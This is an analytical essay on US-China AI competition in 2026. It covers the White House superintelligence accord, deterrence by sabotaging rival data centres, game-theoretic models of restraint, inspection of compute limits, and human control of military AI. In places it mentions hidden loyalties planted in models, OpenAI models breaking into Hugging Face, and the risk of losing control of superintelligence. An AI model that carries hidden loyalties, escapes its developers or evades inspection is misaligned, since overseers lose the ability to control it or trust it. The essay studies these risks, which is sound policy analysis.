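On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord is one page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

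Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. At a meeting on 3 December, the government and the companies set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists 31 December for the internal team and the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards and the committee's first review.

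These measures could make it harder for an executive to secretly plant a loyalty in a model, since more people would examine it. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The accord's stated priorities are cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems they shouldn't. Each company and the auditor it hires decide whether to look for hidden loyalties. Some boards are also weak. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

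The accord offers almost no protection against a head of government who uses the models to seize power. It regulates how companies use their models but not how the president does, and it gives no role to Congress or the courts. Basu (2026) sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Would an authoritarian lead be worse?

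Advocates of a democratic lead reply that the same technology would be more dangerous under China's control. China's leaders would not need to overthrow a democracy, and people's refusal to follow orders is already a weaker check there, one that AI could remove. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to suppress the protests in Tiananmen Square. A court martial sent him to prison, and other commanders carried out the order.

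The reply is convincing as a comparison between an American and a Chinese lead. A one-in-three chance of the United States losing its democracy would still be better than giving the same power to a government that is certain to be undemocratic. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that no country gains a decisive advantage, and it doesn't justify secrecy or haste that makes a seizure of power more likely in the United States.

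The reply is less useful to Americans worried about their own government. A president could use AI against them whether or not it was better than China's, since he would have to overcome American police officers, judges and voters, not China's military. If the United States were six months behind China, it would reach the dangerous capabilities six months after China did. So the danger of a coup would remain whether the United States gave up its lead or extended it. A longer lead could give Congress more time to pass safeguards before those capabilities arrive, but only if American developers used the lead to slow down.

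## Does the pursuit of a democratic lead make conflict more likely?

Trying to win a democratic lead in AI could start a war, or push the United States and China into building AI that nobody can control, even though advocates expect the lead to make war less likely. The danger of war depends largely on what leaders in Beijing and Washington believe AI will do. They have little reason to fight over it if they expect it to improve their armed forces gradually, but if they expect the winner to be able to disarm the loser, the side that is behind may decide to act first.

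### The reason to strike first

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. Racing makes sense only if the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage and governments know this. To be decisive, the technology would have to increase military power suddenly and let its owner disarm a nuclear state before it could retaliate. But a nuclear state that expected this would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. It could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that its opponent would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

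If superintelligence improves military power only gradually, rivals can build their own and keep rough parity, so states gain little by racing. A leader might still slowly widen its lead, as Anthropic hopes. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, because rivals would anticipate it and many of the discoveries would spread across borders.

They consider three ways in which the United States could race without provoking an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but its data centres would be visible to satellites. Or China might believe it could still win, which requires a race so close that the United States would have no time for caution. The United States would also gain little from racing if China could steal the results, and if China couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.

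The reasoning is sound, but states have had similar reasons to attack before and have held back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Attacking American data centres today would be far riskier for China than attacking China's nuclear programme would have been for the United States. Cyber attacks on AI projects are much more plausible than missile strikes, since states already hack each other's companies without going to war.

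*The Manhattan Trap* also distinguishes a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of keeping a general technological advantage. A six-month lead in commercial models fits that policy. But rivals may not see the difference when prominent Americans describe the goal as overwhelming power. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" is especially alarming in Beijing, because the Chinese Communist Party sees the Soviet collapse as a disaster to avoid repeating.

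A war could also start by mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that officials can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so two governments could each expect to win the same war. A race might also leave them less time to think in a crisis and lead them to automate more decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every measure that protects a nuclear arsenal, but a government that wrongly believed its arsenal was vulnerable might still attack first.

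One such mistake may already have nearly caused a clash. According to Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese site Huxiu, CNN reported in September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship during the war with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before a senior analyst rejected the assessment. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the story rests on anonymous sources. If it is true, the danger came from careless use of AI, which a longer lead would not fix.

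### Can both sides hold back?

People who want to race often assume that any agreement would fail because each side would gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that neither side would want to cheat if it trusted the other to hold back. They illustrate this by assigning numbers to how much a state values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
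|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The state does better by holding back whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With these numbers, even very unreliable inspections would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

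The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing while the rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect the winner to risk war, loss of control over its AI and the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner expects the winner to secure freedom for a long time, so he would choose a much higher number. If the value were 9, the state would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival was holding back before holding back itself. Above 10, the state would do better by racing whatever the rival did, so trusting the rival would not give it a reason to hold back.

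A government can also race while admitting that the race is dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build the superintelligence. An agreement would have to lower their estimate of the chance that China will build one, and warnings about AI safety alone might not change the decision.

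### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states can deter each other from seeking dominance without trusting each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A state that tried to gain control of the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They think this deterrence already exists because data centres are easy to attack.

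They describe a series of increasingly aggressive steps:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training data, the weights or the chips.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre, its cooling or its power supply.
4. Armed forces bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. The state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

The second step resembles Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Building data centres underground would offer some protection from bombs but could take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still cause damage.

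Hendrycks and colleagues reject a secret American project to monopolise superintelligence because China would detect it and respond. They also reject a voluntary halt, since armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt and neither side could check the other's compliance. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want states to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, put data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. The threat of sabotage would give a state a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to give states time to make such arrangements, not to last for decades.

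### Problems with the sabotage threat

Sabotage might only delay a project. Stuxnet damaged about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places could restart a damaged training run, perhaps within weeks, and its engineers would still know how they built the model. Sabotage can also make the target more determined. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its secret nuclear weapons programme.

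It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a data centre can train an office assistant one month and a much more dangerous model the next. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms instead of more chips. If automated research sped up progress, a state that waited for proof might act too late, but acting earlier would risk attacking an ordinary business.

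A threat deters only if the target knows about it, so secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks because training runs often fail anyway, so the victim may never learn that anyone interfered. A state that wanted its sabotage to serve as a warning would have to admit to it, and the victim might then feel obliged to retaliate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that the policy relies on threats that could lead to war. They think the situation would be dangerously unstable if developers learned to stop hackers and spies, because only missiles would be left. This is a serious difficulty for advocates of a democratic lead. Aschenbrenner wants much tighter security at American developers, and Anthropic expects better models to strengthen American cyber defences. Both would make it harder for China to steal or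 quietly damage a model, so its remaining ways to stop an American project it feared would be more violent.

Deterrence through AI sabotage is more convincing as an explanation of why rivals might interfere with each other than as a plan for keeping the peace. Nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because both sides can recognise a nuclear attack and know they could survive one long enough to reply, and neither condition has so far held for AI sabotage.

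### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark makes a more basic objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). He thinks developers are much closer to building AI that surpasses humans at everything than to knowing how to control it, whereas Amodei's strategy assumes that the democracies would control the AI they had built. If Tegmark is right, it hardly matters whether an American or a Chinese company gets there first, because neither government would control the result and both countries would lose.

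He recommends that democracies keep developing AI, but as "tool AI", systems built for particular tasks that people know how to control. He also recommends binding safety standards like those for medicines or aircraft. The United States could adopt such standards without waiting for a treaty, because it would not want its own companies to lose control of their systems. China would have the same reason to adopt them, since an uncontrollable AI would also threaten the Communist Party's power.

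The objection depends on how hard control turns out to be. Developers can lose control of a model for a time, as happened when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, but people regained control in that case. Developers might solve the problem before superintelligence arrives, but the evidence doesn't justify confidence that they will. Some people who build the systems share Tegmark's concern. In an essay on 22 November, Wang wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over vastly more capable AI, according to VOA, an American government broadcaster.

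Tegmark's proposal also has a gap, because a state that kept to tool AI would still worry that its rival was secretly building something more powerful. He replies that the rival would not want to lose control either, but that would deter the rival only if it agreed that it would probably lose control.

### Does a longer lead allow more caution?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that a leader with time to spare can afford to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports this with a simple model. Competing teams decide how much time to spend on safety, and each knows how far ahead or behind it is. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to cut corners and overtake it. In months, the share of the full precautions that the leader takes is:

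lead ÷ (time the full precautions would take × hostility)

Hostility is 0 if a team would be just as happy for its rival to win safely, and 1 if it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Suppose the full precautions require 24 months and the leader is six months ahead. If its hostility is 1, it takes a quarter of the precautions. Extending the lead to 12 months would raise that to half, and so would reducing hostility to 0.5 while keeping the six-month lead.

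The model is therefore as much an argument for better relations as for a longer lead. Export controls might lengthen the lead but worsen relations. If they raised the lead from six months to nine and hostility from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader would take half of the precautions both before and after the controls. Nobody can measure hostility this precisely, but the model shows why the controls' effect on China's attitude matters as much as their effect on its chip supply.

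The model also assumes that the leader spends all its spare time on safety. In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry for something similar in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development within the industry, and working towards global cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step by itself, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Neither promise commits the company to a slower pace, and Amodei still thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

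President Trump has rejected even that, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claiming a lead of a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Most measurements put the lead nearer six months. If he is right, the United States has more time for caution than Amodei thinks, but Trump doesn't want to use it. VOA reports that he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

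The current US government has therefore given little sign that it would use a longer lead to slow down. A lead would keep that option open for a future government, but this is a much weaker argument than the claim that a lead makes AI development safer.

### What China says it wants

China has not offered to slow down either. Under its 2017 national AI plan, it aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption and sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 90 per cent of their potential users by 2030.

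China's diplomatic documents are more cautious in tone. A position paper for a UN weapons conference in December 2021 says that states should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage and that weapons should remain under human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a prudent approach to military AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. This obviously refers to American export controls and to coalitions like the one Amodei proposed a year later.

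A country that is behind gives up little by opposing absolute advantage, and China has been reluctant to accept even mild commitments. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. China attended the summit but did not endorse the plan.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's published plans emphasize AI adoption, which fits this view, although they would not reveal secret projects. If the paper is right, American talk of a race could help push China into one. American restraint would also be less risky, at least for a while, than advocates of a lead assume.

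### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. At their second meeting, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

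Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them would be useful because an accident in either country could harm the other. But testing methods can also reveal what a model can do, so both governments have reason to keep their best methods secret.

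Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and he said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but doesn't mention military use.

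The leaders put other promises in writing. On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a more specific promise on AI, agreeing that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

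| Date | Understanding | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Official accounts of the meeting |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet |
| November 2026 | Nuclear war must never be fought | Joint declaration with Russia |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent's interview |

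Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "major" is vague. Under one reading, a general could approve a campaign and let machines choose every target. That reading would permit most of what armed forces now want to do with AI.

The competition continued during these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States introduced its rule on remote access to chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Bessent calls a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

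Military contacts have grown too. The two armed forces held talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November and on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, says in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) that the United States doesn't seek regime change in China but insists on a favourable balance of power in the region. A planned memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. By 3 December, Trump and Xi had not yet held their fourth meeting, expected at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

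An incident channel could help in a case like the cargo ship's, where one phone call might correct a false report, but only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What inspectors would have to show

Neither country could rely on a limit on AI development unless it could detect cheating in time to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency follows a similar rule, aiming to discover within about a month whether a state has diverted plutonium or highly enriched uranium that it could quickly turn into a bomb. If a secret AI project needed six months to produce a dangerous advantage, inspectors would have to find it early enough for the other country to resume its own work or stop the project.

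Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Large clusters are fairly easy to find because they need big buildings, cooling and as much electricity as a small city. But public estimates of China's compute are very rough, and an inspector who doesn't know whether China has one million advanced chips or several million can't rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are used for. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, and they suggest keeping such projects away from computers that run military AI. That may be too optimistic, because developers can move chips between training models and serving customers. Satellites can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is serving customers or training a new model. Katzke and Futerman concede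 that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, after two years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. Inspectors would have to test models as well as count chips, and governments would have to lower the limit regularly.

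Giving inspectors this access could expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that many arms treaties fail because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal information that an enemy could use. An inspector who can examine a training run might learn how to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code and report only whether the project broke the rules. Both governments would have to trust that system, and nobody has shown that it would work against a state determined to deceive it.

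A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be even harder to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software change could remove the approval step on the first day of a war. Inspectors could examine records of past approvals, but armed forces would be reluctant to hand them over, and the records would not show whether an officer would approve strikes in the next operation.
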